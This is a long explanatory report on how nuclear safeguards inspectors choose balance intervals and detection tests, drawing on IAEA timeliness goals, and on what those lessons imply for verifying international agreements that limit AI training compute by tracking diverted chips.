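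*Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, a later comparison of the most common tests, starts from the same conflict, that no test can be both the most sensitive and the fastest. The mathematics is also less complete for speed than for sensitivity. Avenhaus (1984) could state the best test explicitly for a fixed period such as a year, but had only a general framework for an endless series of balances. Part of the difficulty is that most tests will eventually raise a false alarm if testing never stops, so a yearly false-alarm budget no longer makes sense. Statisticians fix the average time between false alarms instead.

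### Adding the balances together

An inspector who has closed twelve balances can test them together instead of one at a time. In 1981 Avenhaus and J. L. Jaech worked out the best way to combine them. If the inspector knew how the diverter would divide the loss among the balance periods, a standard theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, would give the best test. That test is a weighted sum of the figures for material unaccounted for (MUF), with weights that fit the pattern of loss. Since the inspector does not know the pattern, Avenhaus and Jaech looked for the test with the highest guaranteed detection probability, which is the probability of detecting a loss that follows the pattern hardest for that test to detect.

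The answer was to add up all the MUFs with equal weights and test the total once, at the end. Avenhaus and colleagues set out the result in their 1985 report. For a 5% false-alarm probability it is

guaranteed detection probability = Φ(M/σ_total − 1.645)

where σ_total is the standard deviation of the total MUF. This is the formula for a single yearly balance, and a little algebra shows why. If S stands for a measured stock and T for the net transfers in an interval, then

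MUF₁ + MUF₂ = (S₀ + T₁ − S₁) + (S₁ + T₂ − S₂) = S₀ + T₁ + T₂ − S₂

The intermediate stock S₁ cancels out, along with any error in measuring it, so an inspector who uses this test could have skipped the intermediate stocktakings.

The extra measurements add nothing because the worst diverter imitates measurement error. If nobody stole anything but the errors happened to add up to M over the year, more of that total would typically fall in the intervals where errors are larger or more closely linked to errors in the others. A diverter who removes plutonium in the same proportions produces a series that looks like an unlucky year. Only the total is unusual, so the inspector gains nothing from the separate figures. When the intervals are all alike, the proportions are nearly equal, and the worst pattern is close to removing the same amount in each interval.

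A real diverter might not manage this, because it would mean starting at the beginning of the accounting year, taking almost the same amount in every interval and waiting until the end for the full quantity. Someone who starts halfway through, stops early or takes a large batch leaves a pattern that the intermediate balances can reveal. To get the guarantee, the inspector also has to wait until the last balance before giving a verdict.

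One compromise is to test the running total of the MUFs at every closing. The inspector can signal a loss at any closing, but can conclude that nothing is missing only after the last one. Avenhaus and colleagues tried this on two consecutive five-day balances with a loss of 19.9 kg. A single test of the total at the end had a 95% chance of detecting the loss when the diverter took half in each interval, the worst pattern for that test. Testing the running total at both closings had a 94% chance for the same pattern, and a 93% chance when the diverter took everything in the second interval, the worst pattern for the running total.

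The inspector therefore gives up about two percentage points of guaranteed detection for the chance of an alarm after five days instead of ten. The loss is small because both totals include the first interval's errors. If one gives a false alarm, the other is likely to give one too, so the thresholds do not have to rise as much as they would for separate tests.

### What the Karlsruhe figures show

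These two balances come from a model of the Karlsruhe reference plant, in which Avenhaus and colleagues assumed one balance every five working days for 60 intervals, or 300 working days (18 months of operation). The table gives sigma-MUF for balances of different lengths, and the losses that a single test would detect with 50% and 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm probability.

| Period of the balance | Sigma-MUF | Loss for 50% detection | Loss for 95% detection |
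|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 4.0 kg | 6.6 kg | 13 kg |
| 10 days | 6.0 kg | 9.9 kg | 20 kg |
| 300 days, instruments recalibrated every 5 days | 20.8 kg | 34 kg | 68 kg |
| 300 days, systematic errors persist | 154 kg | 254 kg | 508 kg |

The report gives 1.8 kg for 50% detection over five days, but this must be a slip, since its own formula gives 6.6 kg.

Almost all of the 154 kg comes from the 1% systematic error that the model includes for measuring the dissolved fuel entering the plant. About 15 tonnes of plutonium enters in 300 days, and 1% of that is 150 kg. Taking more inventories doesn't reduce this error, but recalibrating the instruments after every interval lowers sigma-MUF to 20.8 kg.

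Closing the balance every five days is far better for detecting abrupt diversion at such a plant, and it gives inspectors a result within days. Suppose somebody takes 19 kg within one interval. If inspectors test all 60 balances separately and keep the overall false-alarm probability at 5%, each threshold has to be about 3.1 sigma, but they still have roughly a 95% chance of detecting the loss. If they wait for the overall balance, which has a sigma-MUF of 154 kg, the chance is about 6%, hardly more than the false-alarm probability.

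Slow losses are harder to judge because the result depends on how slow and steady they are. Avenhaus and colleagues compared the running total with tests that look for changes in the series. For a change-detecting test, the inspector first predicts each new MUF from the earlier ones and keeps only the difference. If a badly calibrated instrument adds 2 kg to every MUF, the error shows up in the early figures, so subtracting the prediction removes most of it. The remaining differences are much less noisy, which makes a new loss easier to detect.

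The inspector can then add up these differences from one closing to the next, resetting the sum to zero whenever it turns negative, and signal a loss when the sum exceeds a limit. Statisticians call this a CUSUM test or Page's test, and factories use it for quality control. In the version below, the inspector looks for falls as well as rises.

| How the diverter takes the plutonium | Total loss | Running total | Change-detecting CUSUM test |
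|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts in 40 consecutive intervals out of 60 | 50 kg | 6–12% | 96% or more |
| Two bursts of six intervals each | 50 kg | 6–9% | Over 99% |
| Eight removals, one every fifth interval | 50 kg | 6–9% | 94% or more |
| Equal amounts in all 60 intervals | 50 kg | 9% | 5% |
| Equal amounts in all 60 intervals | 500 kg | 90% | 26% |

The change-detecting test finds a 50 kg loss in at least 94% of cases for the patterns in the first three rows. If the diverter takes the same amount in every interval, the test finds the loss only about 5% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm, because the predictions have adjusted for the theft as they would for a badly calibrated instrument. Even when the steady loss is 500 kg, more than 60 significant quantities, the test misses it about three times in four.

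The best guaranteed probability of detecting a 50 kg diversion, which comes from testing the overall total, is also only about 9%. The figures above 94% therefore apply to a diverter who starts late, stops early or works in bursts, and would not apply to one who understood the test.

The speed of detection also depends on changes in the MUF series. When the diverter took plutonium in bursts, the alarm came on average about two to four intervals after the first removal. When a steady loss ran from the first interval to the fortieth, the tests hardly reacted until it stopped. The sudden fall in the MUFs then triggered the alarm, around the fiftieth interval on average. By then the diverter would have had all 50 kg for ten intervals, or 50 working days.

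Avenhaus and colleagues recommended using one test based on the running total alongside one that detects changes, and splitting the allowed false-alarm probability between them. They thought the pair could cover most of the patterns they had considered. No combination of tests can raise the guaranteed detection probability above about 9%, because that is already the best possible against the worst pattern. Recalibration would help much more. With a sigma-MUF of 20.8 kg, the guaranteed probability of detecting 50 kg would be about 78%.

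### Daily or ten-day balances?

In the 1983 workshop report, Gupta describes an earlier set of Karlsruhe simulations that compared balance intervals by applying a change-detecting test to losses of about 30 kg of plutonium. When the diverter took the plutonium over 10, 20 or 30 days, the test detected more than 95% of the losses. When the diversion took 40 to 200 days, the detection probability was about 25% with daily balances and 78% with balances every ten days.

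The longer interval helped because each stocktaking has an error of about 2.1 kg. Two stocktakings contribute an error of about 3.0 kg to every MUF, whatever the interval. If somebody takes 30 kg over 100 days, a daily balance contains a loss of 0.3 kg, a tenth of that error, while a ten-day balance contains a loss of 3 kg, about the same as the error. Below a certain interval, closing more often mostly produces more balances in which the stocktaking error is much larger than the loss.

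The comparison may favour the longer interval somewhat. The losses began after about 21 loss-free intervals, which the test used as its baseline for normal running. If that number was the same for every interval length, the ten-day balances had a baseline of about 210 days and the daily balances only about 21. In practice, inspectors cannot be sure that any period in a plant's history was free of losses.

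The workshop's participants still concluded that NRTA was more sensitive and faster than conventional accountancy. This is consistent with the 1974 theorem, because the simulated losses started after a period without losses and changed the series, and the participants did not restrict themselves to separate tests. But they worked mainly with simulated data and assumed that the plutonium in the extraction columns stayed constant, so their figures are close to the best a real plant could achieve.

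### When monthly balances beat a yearly one

According to Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, a proof showed that a plant is more likely to detect the least detectable steady loss with a yearly balance than with monthly ones. Some people in the 1980s still believed that monthly balances gave the higher detection probability. Supporters of the proof conceded that frequent balances were quicker and did better against abrupt diversion, and statisticians soon proposed combined tests to cover both kinds of loss.

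Bonner and colleagues, most of them at the IAEA, simulated twelve monthly balances at small hypothetical plants. Two of the plants each received 4 kg a month, with random and systematic errors of 1%, but one held a stock of 40 kg and the other held 4 kg. The combined test runs two CUSUM tests on the differences from prediction, one for sudden losses and one for slow losses. The table converts their losses to kilograms and adds the result of a single yearly test, calculated from the same error model.

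| | Plant with 40 kg in stock | Plant with 4 kg in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma-MUF, one month | 0.57 kg | 0.10 kg |
| Sigma-MUF, one year | 0.91 kg | 0.71 kg |
| **Equal loss every month, yearly total** | **2.1 kg** | **0.35 kg** |
| Separate monthly tests | 7% | 7% |
| Combined test | 74% | 10% |
| One yearly test | 73% | 13% |
| **Whole loss in the sixth month** | **1.7 kg** | **0.29 kg** |
| Separate monthly tests | 58% | 60% |
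| Combined test | 98% | 76% |
| One yearly test | 60% | 11% |

At the plant with the large stock, stocktaking causes most of the error in a monthly balance. Separate monthly tests are nearly useless against the steady loss, as the 1974 theorem suggests, but the combined test detects it as well as the yearly test does. The combined test also detects almost all the sudden losses, so there is little reason to wait for the end of the year.

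At the plant with the small stock, a monthly balance is very accurate, and systematic error in transfers is the largest source of uncertainty over the year. The combined test detects a sudden loss of about 0.3 kg three times out of four, compared with one time in nine for the yearly test. Neither test is likely to detect a steady loss of 0.35 kg, which is only half the yearly sigma-MUF.

So the gain from closing more often depends on where the errors come from, and the inspector also has to know how large they are. The differences from prediction depend on the assumed variances of the MUFs and the correlations between them, which an operator can only estimate. Bonner and colleagues repeated their simulation with an uncertainty of 30% in the estimated size of the random errors and 50% in that of the systematic ones. For a loss spread over four months at the large-stock plant, the running total's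 detection probability could then range from 11% to 92%, while the combined test's stayed above 95%.

Burr and Hamada (2014), in *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data*, were more cautious about the same kind of test. They found that across many idealised plants it still worked despite modest errors in the estimates, but that it might not at a particular plant. An inspector would therefore have to repeat the calculation with a plant's own errors before relying on a published detection probability.

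### Smaller areas and quicker measurements

How much of the plant a balance covers matters as well as how often it is closed. Burr's *Material Balance Areas and Frequencies For Large Reprocessing Plants*, written when the IAEA was preparing to inspect the new plant in Japan, recommended frequent balances over small areas, down to individual tanks where possible. Measurement errors at these plants are often a roughly constant percentage of the amount measured, so the uncertainty is much larger for a whole plant's yearly throughput than for a few days' work in one tank. Even with frequent balances over small areas, Burr expected trickle diversion to remain hard to detect statistically.

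The 1974 argument still partly applies to small areas. Ten areas with ten closings each give 100 balances, and if inspectors test them separately, they again have to raise the thresholds to limit false alarms. A diverter could also take a little from each tank instead of a little each week. Small areas help most with a sudden loss from one place, because the inspector compares the loss with the error of one tank rather than of the whole plant. Gupta mentions a related proposal by K. Ikawa to build a plant as two parallel lines, each with half the capacity, which might make protracted diversion significantly easier to detect.

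In practice, large reprocessing plants close a balance about every 10 to 30 days, according to *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015). Operators who close one every day usually have to take shortcuts. At Britain's THORP plant, the operator could measure the volume in a tank every few seconds but measured plutonium concentrations much less often, so it closed full balances less than once a week. For the roughly daily balances in between, it inferred the concentration from the density of the solution.

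Burr and colleagues describe how a diverter could exploit this by removing solution from a tank and replacing it with the same volume of another liquid of the right density. The daily balance would look normal. At a plant that processes about 50 kg of plutonium a day, the concentrations downstream could return to their expected values before the operator measured them for the next monthly balance. Closing the balance more often helps against this diverter only if the operator also measures the plutonium more often.

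The quick measurements are more useful while a tank is idle, because systematic errors nearly cancel between two readings of the same tank. A simple removal is therefore much easier to detect than it is during a transfer.

Burr and colleagues also considered separating how often inspectors examine the data from how often they decide whether to raise an alarm. Inspectors might evaluate the figures every day or every ten days but make the formal decision once a year, when many plants shut down for a clean-out anyway. A yearly decision avoids dividing the false-alarm budget among dozens of decisions, but on its own it would bring back the yearly wait that frequent closing was meant to end.

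## How did nuclear inspectors decide how often to look?

An inspector can use the statistics to work out what they would detect with each balance interval, but not how long a delay is acceptable. To decide that, the IAEA estimated how long a state would need to turn each kind of diverted material into bomb parts, and set the time between checks accordingly.

The standard safeguards agreement of 1972 calls for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" but does not define "timely" or "significant". Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, describes how the IAEA gave the problem to a group of technical advisers, who worked on it for several years. In 1977 they proposed values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. They offered these as provisional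 guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

### Conversion times and timeliness goals

The conversion times below come from the current IAEA glossary (2022) and cover the time until the metal components of a bomb are finished. The timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition and are the longest the agency aims to take to detect a diversion.

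| Diverted material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as powder, solution, unused fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

At least 20% of highly enriched uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Like plutonium, it can be used in a bomb without further enrichment, but a state would first have to enrich the uranium in the last row or irradiate it in a reactor.

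The 2022 glossary no longer lists the three goals, but still links the frequency of inspections to timeliness goals. At least the one-month goal is still in use. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency reminded Iran in July 2025 that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month.

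Conversion time excludes moving the material to the workshop, assembling the bomb and everything after that, so a usable weapon would take longer. On the other hand, the agency assumes that the state already has all the necessary plants, has practised with substitute metals, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb.

This assumption matters most for used fuel, because a state first has to extract the plutonium. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study of a small, improvised reprocessing plant that would take four to six months to build and could produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week after starting up. The IAEA's estimate excludes construction time, because the state could have built the plant in secret before diverting any fuel.

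### A yearly inventory with quicker checks between

To meet a one-month goal, inspectors have to check at least once a month, since a thief may act just after they leave. But they don't verify a full inventory each time. The agency's inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. The first concerns whether a significant quantity has gone missing over the whole balance period, even if it was taken in small amounts. The second concerns whether anyone has removed a significant quantity abruptly.

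Inspectors meet the quantity component with a physical inventory verification, usually once a year, when the operator takes a full inventory and closes the balance. They meet the timeliness component with interim inventory verifications during the year. A plutonium store would need one yearly verification and eleven interim ones, while a used-fuel store would need one yearly verification and three interim ones. For low-enriched uranium, the yearly verification is enough. At Tokai and Rokkasho, where the plutonium was in solution, frequent balances served the purpose of interim verifications.

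An interim check can be less exact because it only has to reveal a large, sudden loss. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wants 8 kg can empty four cans. The IAEA calculates how many cans to check with the formula

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of cans, D is the number a thief would have to empty and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. The agency commonly uses three verification levels, and for this store they give the following samples:

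| Verification level | Chance of picking an empty can | Cans to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 11 |
| Medium | 50% | 32 |
| High | 90% | 88 |

An inspector who accepts the medium level for interim checks opens 32 cans a month instead of 88. If the thief leaves the cans empty and the inspector draws a new random sample each time, the chance of having found an empty can rises from 50% after the first check to about 88% after the third. Repeated tests of material unaccounted for (MUF) need higher thresholds to limit false alarms, but false alarms are rarely a problem when checking for empty cans, because measurement error won't make a full can look empty.

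A patient thief could instead take 40 g from every can. That also adds up to 8 kg, but each can is only 2% light and would pass a rough check. Finding this loss takes precise measurements, which are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save most of them for the yearly inventory. A thief might also fill the empty cans with dummy material or borrow plutonium from another site while the inspectors are there. The IAEA sometimes inspects several facilities at once to prevent borrowing.

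### What a random date adds

If interim checks come on fixed dates, a thief knows how long each gap will last. Avenhaus and Spannagel (1993), in *Accountancy under Typical Operational Strategies used in Tritium Processing*, calculated the effect of choosing the date at random. They designed the scheme for a laboratory at Karlsruhe that handled tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that fusion power plants would use as fuel.

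The scheme divides the year into ten periods. In each of the first nine, the laboratory's process discharges a little tritium into a waste tank, and the operator can only roughly estimate how much. In the tenth, the contents of the tank go back into the process, where the operator can measure them well. The inspector always checks the balance at the end of the year, and also checks it after one of the first nine periods, chosen at random with equal probability.

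The interim check is much less accurate than the year-end one. At the end of the year, only the opening and closing inventories matter, and the balance has a standard deviation of 0.014 g. After five periods, the balance also includes five rough waste estimates, and its standard deviation is 0.10 g, about seven times as large.

Suppose a loss builds up steadily from the start of the year and is so large that any check would reveal it. With only the year-end check, detection takes ten periods, or a year. Adding the single random check cuts the average to (1 + 2 + … + 9)/9 = 5 periods, or six months.

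The saving is smaller if the interim check might miss the loss. The table uses Avenhaus and Spannagel's error figures, with a 5% false-alarm probability for each test. The year-end check would almost certainly reveal all three losses.

| Steady loss over the year | Average time to detection |
|---|---|
| Very large | 5.0 periods |
| 0.5 g | 6.9 periods |
| 0.2 g | 9.0 periods |

The extra test also nearly doubles the chance of a false alarm during the year, from 5% to just under 10%.

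But a fixed check after the fifth period would also find the very large loss after five periods, so that saving comes from having a second check. Random timing matters more for a sudden theft. Avenhaus and Spannagel's formula for this case omits the possibility that the interim check comes before the theft. With that included, a large theft just after the middle of the year goes undetected for 3.9 periods on average, compared with 5 if the check always comes at mid-year. For a theft at the start of the year, the average is 5 periods with random or fixed timing.

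A thief who can choose the date therefore gains as much time on average as before, but can no longer rely on it. Suppose the thief needs four periods, nearly five months, to make use of the tritium. Stealing at the start of the year always leaves enough time before a fixed mid-year check, but a random check has a 44% chance of coming within those four periods. A thief who needs six periods would do better against the random check, because the fixed one would always come within those six periods.

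The inspector can improve on this by making some dates more likely than others. Suppose the chances of a check after each of the first six periods are 1/9, 1/8, 1/7, 1/6, 1/5 and 1/4, with the tiny remainder on the seventh. A large theft in any of the first six periods then takes about 4.0 periods to detect on average. Later thefts are detected sooner, at the year-end check. Compared with the best fixed date, choosing the date at random in this way shortens the longest average wait by one period, or about five weeks, with no extra inspections.

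The IAEA inspects on random dates, especially at plants that make reactor fuel. Operators there submit their operating data to a "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice, so operators have to commit to their figures before knowing whether anyone will check them.

### Is a month soon enough?

Thomas Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the agency's goals were far too slow. He accepted the estimate of 7 to 10 days for metal and supported it with the history of the Hiroshima bomb. The factory at Oak Ridge had probably not produced enough uranium for the bomb before 14 July 1945, and the last finished components left New Mexico by air on 26 July. Allowing two days to ship the metal to Los Alamos, he estimated that the laboratory had made the last parts in nine days or less.

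Cochran found the one-month goal for metal puzzling, because a state could divert the metal just after an inspection and finish the components about three weeks before the next one. He also thought three weeks was too long for powders and solutions, because a small shielded laboratory could turn a few significant quantities of plutonium into metal within days.

For low-enriched uranium, Cochran argued that a small secret enrichment plant could cut the conversion time to weeks or months. Enriching fresh reactor fuel is much easier than enriching natural uranium. He calculated that to make one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium a year, a state would need about 1,080 centrifuges of one common type if it started from natural uranium, but about 180 if it started from reactor fuel and left more uranium-235 in the waste.

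Cochran's other criticism was that detection is useful only if it leaves time to act. Detection and response together must take less time than conversion. If metal takes ten days to convert and inspectors find the loss on the second day, other governments have eight days to respond. Cochran thought this was too short for the agency's staff to report to its governing board and the board to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work.

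If that is right, more frequent inspections cannot solve the problem for material this close to a weapon. Cochran wanted the goals lowered to the shortest conversion times, but he also wanted limits on states without nuclear weapons. They would be barred from holding a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and from operating enrichment plants, or reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger.

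The IAEA has limited freedom to shorten its inspection intervals. Its standard agreement requires it to avoid hampering a country's economic development and to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. The agreement also limits inspector-days. At a reactor or sealed store, the maximum is 50 a year, or about four for each monthly visit. One inspector visiting once a week would need 52. At larger plutonium plants, the limit grows with the square root of the amount of plutonium, so a plant that handles four times as much gets only twice as many inspector-days. Cochran reported that, in practice, inspections took place less often than the goals required because of limited resources and resistance from member countries.

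The agency also relies on deterrence. A government that expects inspectors to discover a theft within a month may decide against it, even if nobody could stop the bomb in time. The IAEA says this effect is essentially impossible to quantify, so it is hard to weigh against Cochran's objection. Still, the objection applies most strongly when a government has already decided to accept being caught.

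The agency accepts longer delays in some countries. It assumes short conversion times because a state might have secret plants ready. That assumption is less plausible if the agency has reviewed the whole country and found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities, so inspectors can then do less at some facilities. To qualify, a country must have accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. In 2024 the agency reached this conclusion for 75 of the 137 countries with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

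This is a reasonable way to use scarce inspectors, but it is risky if the conclusion is wrong. If the agency missed a hidden plant, it could allow a longer delay even though the plant had shortened the real conversion time. Cochran quotes Marvin Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year might cover only about 500 square metres. The agency created the additional protocol after the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

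### What the agency does now

*Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) distinguishes three approaches to planning inspections. The agency originally planned inspections facility by facility. Around 2000 it introduced integrated safeguards, which allowed less inspection effort in countries with no sign of secret activities. In 2004 it began planning for each state as a whole.

The older rules based inspection frequency on the type of facility and the amount and type of material, on the assumption that any state might be able to convert material quickly. Under the newer approach, IAEA staff map the routes by which a particular country could obtain one significant quantity of material in metal form. They set targets for each route, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity within a given time, and then choose how often and how thoroughly to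 inspect. Where no such plan exists, the older rules still largely apply.

Recent inspections still fit the familiar intervals. In early June 2026, inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant for what the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) calls a regular quarterly verification. That interval matches the three-month goal for used fuel.

The agency has been unable to keep to its schedule for Iran's enriched uranium. It stopped inspections when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. It estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, which contains roughly ten significant quantities. By the end of July the one-month goal had passed, and the agency told Iran that verification was overdue. A chip agreement would also have to state an interval before inspectors could call a missed count overdue.

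Satellite images later showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles were carrying. By September 2026, the agency had had no view of the stockpile for more than a year, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

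## How soon could diverted AI chips be put to use?

The conversion times that nuclear inspectors use range from about a week for plutonium metal to a year for natural uranium. An inspectorate for AI chips would need similar estimates. Someone who diverts chips has to move them, install them with power, cooling and networking, and then run them long enough to produce the feared result, which might be a new AI model larger than the agreement allows, an existing model with new abilities, or work done by a model they already have.

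For a new model, the conversion time is

moving time + installation time + C/(N × r)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations that the training needs, N is the number of chips and r is the number of useful operations that each chip performs in a day.

### Moving and installing the chips

A prepared state could probably move its chips quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate in *How to Catch a GPU* that a working installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container. At that density, 10,000 chips would fill 100 containers, which a government could move by road within days. Smuggling them across a border in small lots would take longer. The examples below assume that moving the chips takes one week.

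The Colossus cluster, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Tennessee, is a well-documented example of how quickly chips can be installed. Fortune (2024) reported Musk's statement that 100,000 H100 chips had come online there in 122 days. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had told the company to expect 24 months, and it added another 100,000 chips in a further 92 days. The last step, from the arrival of the first rack of equipment to the start of training, took 19 days, IT-Online reported.

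A state that began with an empty site would need about the 122 days, and probably more. One that already had a hall with power and cooling would need only the 19 days. The IAEA assumes that a state has built its secret plants before it diverts any plutonium, and a cautious chip inspectorate would assume the same about data centres. The 19 days could be too short an estimate, because xAI had Nvidia's help and no need for secrecy, and may have begun training before all its chips were running. It could also be too long, because xAI was installing far more chips than most diverters would have.

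The diverter might not need a new building. Koopmanschap and Barten put the power demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, and cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have more capacity than that. A government could replace the ordinary computers in one of them with the diverted chips. For 100,000 chips, it would need about 100 megawatts, either at one site or split across several smaller ones.

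Splitting a training run between sites is harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a run divided among 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, and suggests that a state would accept a cost penalty of, say, 30%. If the penalty were extra time, a 29-day run would take 38 days.

### How long the computing takes

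Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they achieve only a fraction of this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses 40% as an example for training, which gives about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, or 3.5×10^19 a day. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations.

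The table adds the other stages. The column for a prepared site allows 7 days for moving the chips and 19 for installing them, and the last column replaces the 19 days with 122.

| H100 chips | Operations needed | Computing alone | Total, prepared site | Total, new site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^24 | 29 days | 55 days | 158 days |
| 1,000 | 10^25 | 290 days | 315 days | 418 days |
| 10,000 | 10^24 | 3 days | 29 days | 132 days |
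| 10,000 | 10^25 | 29 days | 55 days | 158 days |
| 10,000 | 10^26 | 290 days | 315 days | 418 days |
| 100,000 | 10^25 | 3 days | 29 days | 132 days |
| 100,000 | 10^26 | 29 days | 55 days | 158 days |

A run of 10^26 operations would take 1,000 chips almost eight years. 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10^24 in seven hours, so moving and installing them would take up nearly all of the conversion time. Stealing more chips saves a diverter much time only while computing is the longest stage.

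*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, would cap new training runs at 10^24 operations, the smallest target in the table. Some well-known models of that year took more than this to train. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10^24 operations, which 10,000 H100s could perform in 9 days, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10^24, which they could perform in 14 days.

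The leading companies' largest runs are much bigger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the biggest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that frontier development tends to take multiple months. Similarly, a run of 5×10^26 operations, about the size of the largest by late 2025, would occupy 100,000 H100s for 145 days.

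All these times depend on the assumed chip speed. The draft agreement assumes that developers train with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that they use 50% of its capacity. Each chip then does 2.5 times as much work, and the 29 days become 12. Newer chips shorten the computing further. If a chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in the same format, 4,000 of them would do the work of 10,000 H100s. Counting in H100-equivalents allows for this, but inspectors would have to keep the conversion rates up to date. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 cabinet already exceeds the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft would let anyone keep unmonitored.

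Developers rarely get a large model right in one training run. The Carnegie Endowment notes that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its computing power for research rather than for training or running its public models. A state without a tested training recipe would need extra months for experiments. Inspectors could not count on that delay, because the state might have finished its experiments legally before the agreement began.

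### New models, modified models and models already in hand

Developers often continue training a finished model to improve it or give it new skills. This post-training can take far less computing than the original run, and the draft agreement sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 operations for it. A diverter would reach that ceiling in about 3 days with 1,000 H100s, or 29 days with 100.

Anyone who diverted chips would have many existing models to start from. By the draft's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. For many of these, the developers had released the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

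One weakness of the draft is that, on its own assumptions, the owner of a permitted cluster could pass the post-training ceiling of 10^23 operations in about ten weeks without diverting any chips. By its calculation, 16 H100s, the largest cluster it would leave unmonitored, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, where its monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach 10^24. At the same rate, they would reach 10^23 in 73 days.

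Diverted chips could be put to use soonest for inference, or running a finished model, because useful work can begin once the chips have power. Inference also needs less networking than training, since copies of a model can work on separate tasks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes groups of 128 chips that could produce text efficiently with only a slow connection to the outside. A diverter could scatter such groups among many buildings.

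Suppose a diverter wants many copies of a model to search another country's computer networks for weaknesses, and the search takes four days. The diverter would have the results in four days if the chips were already running, but would wait about a month if moving and installing them first took 26 days.

This works only if the diverter has a good enough model. The draft agreement is meant to stop training before anyone creates a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, but it says that once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference as well.

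### What would a significant quantity of chips be?

The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg. The closest equivalent for chips is in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), which assumes that a violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. That many H100s would perform between 1.3×10^26 and 1.3×10^27 operations in that time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues later set the threshold for large-scale AI at thousands of high-end chips over multiple months.

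Both definitions include a time, and any definition for chips has to, because a small number of chips can do the same computing as a large number if they run for longer. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

N = C/(r × t)

where t is the number of days that the chips can run before somebody stops them.

The answer also depends on which training runs the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals. Besides Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 operations, one proposal bans training runs above 10^25 and two ban those above 10^27. The table gives the number of H100s needed to reach each ceiling, again assuming they run at 40% of capacity.

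| Ceiling | In 30 days | In 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (post-training) | 96 | 32 | 8 |
| 10^24 | 965 | 320 | 79 |
| 10^25 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10^27 | 960,000 | 320,000 | 79,000 |

A significant quantity could be eight chips or nearly a million, depending on the ceiling. Negotiators would have to choose that ceiling before the inspectorate could work out how many missing chips matter. The time t links this number to the balance interval. If inspectors find a loss within 30 days of the chips starting to run, a diverter needs about twelve times as many chips as if they take a year to find it.

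The significant quantity would also shrink. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the number needed falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required about 1,000 in 2024, and a significant quantity of 3,200 chips would fall to about 120 in three years.

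Progress may also come in jumps. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. The agreement would restrict AI research partly for this reason.

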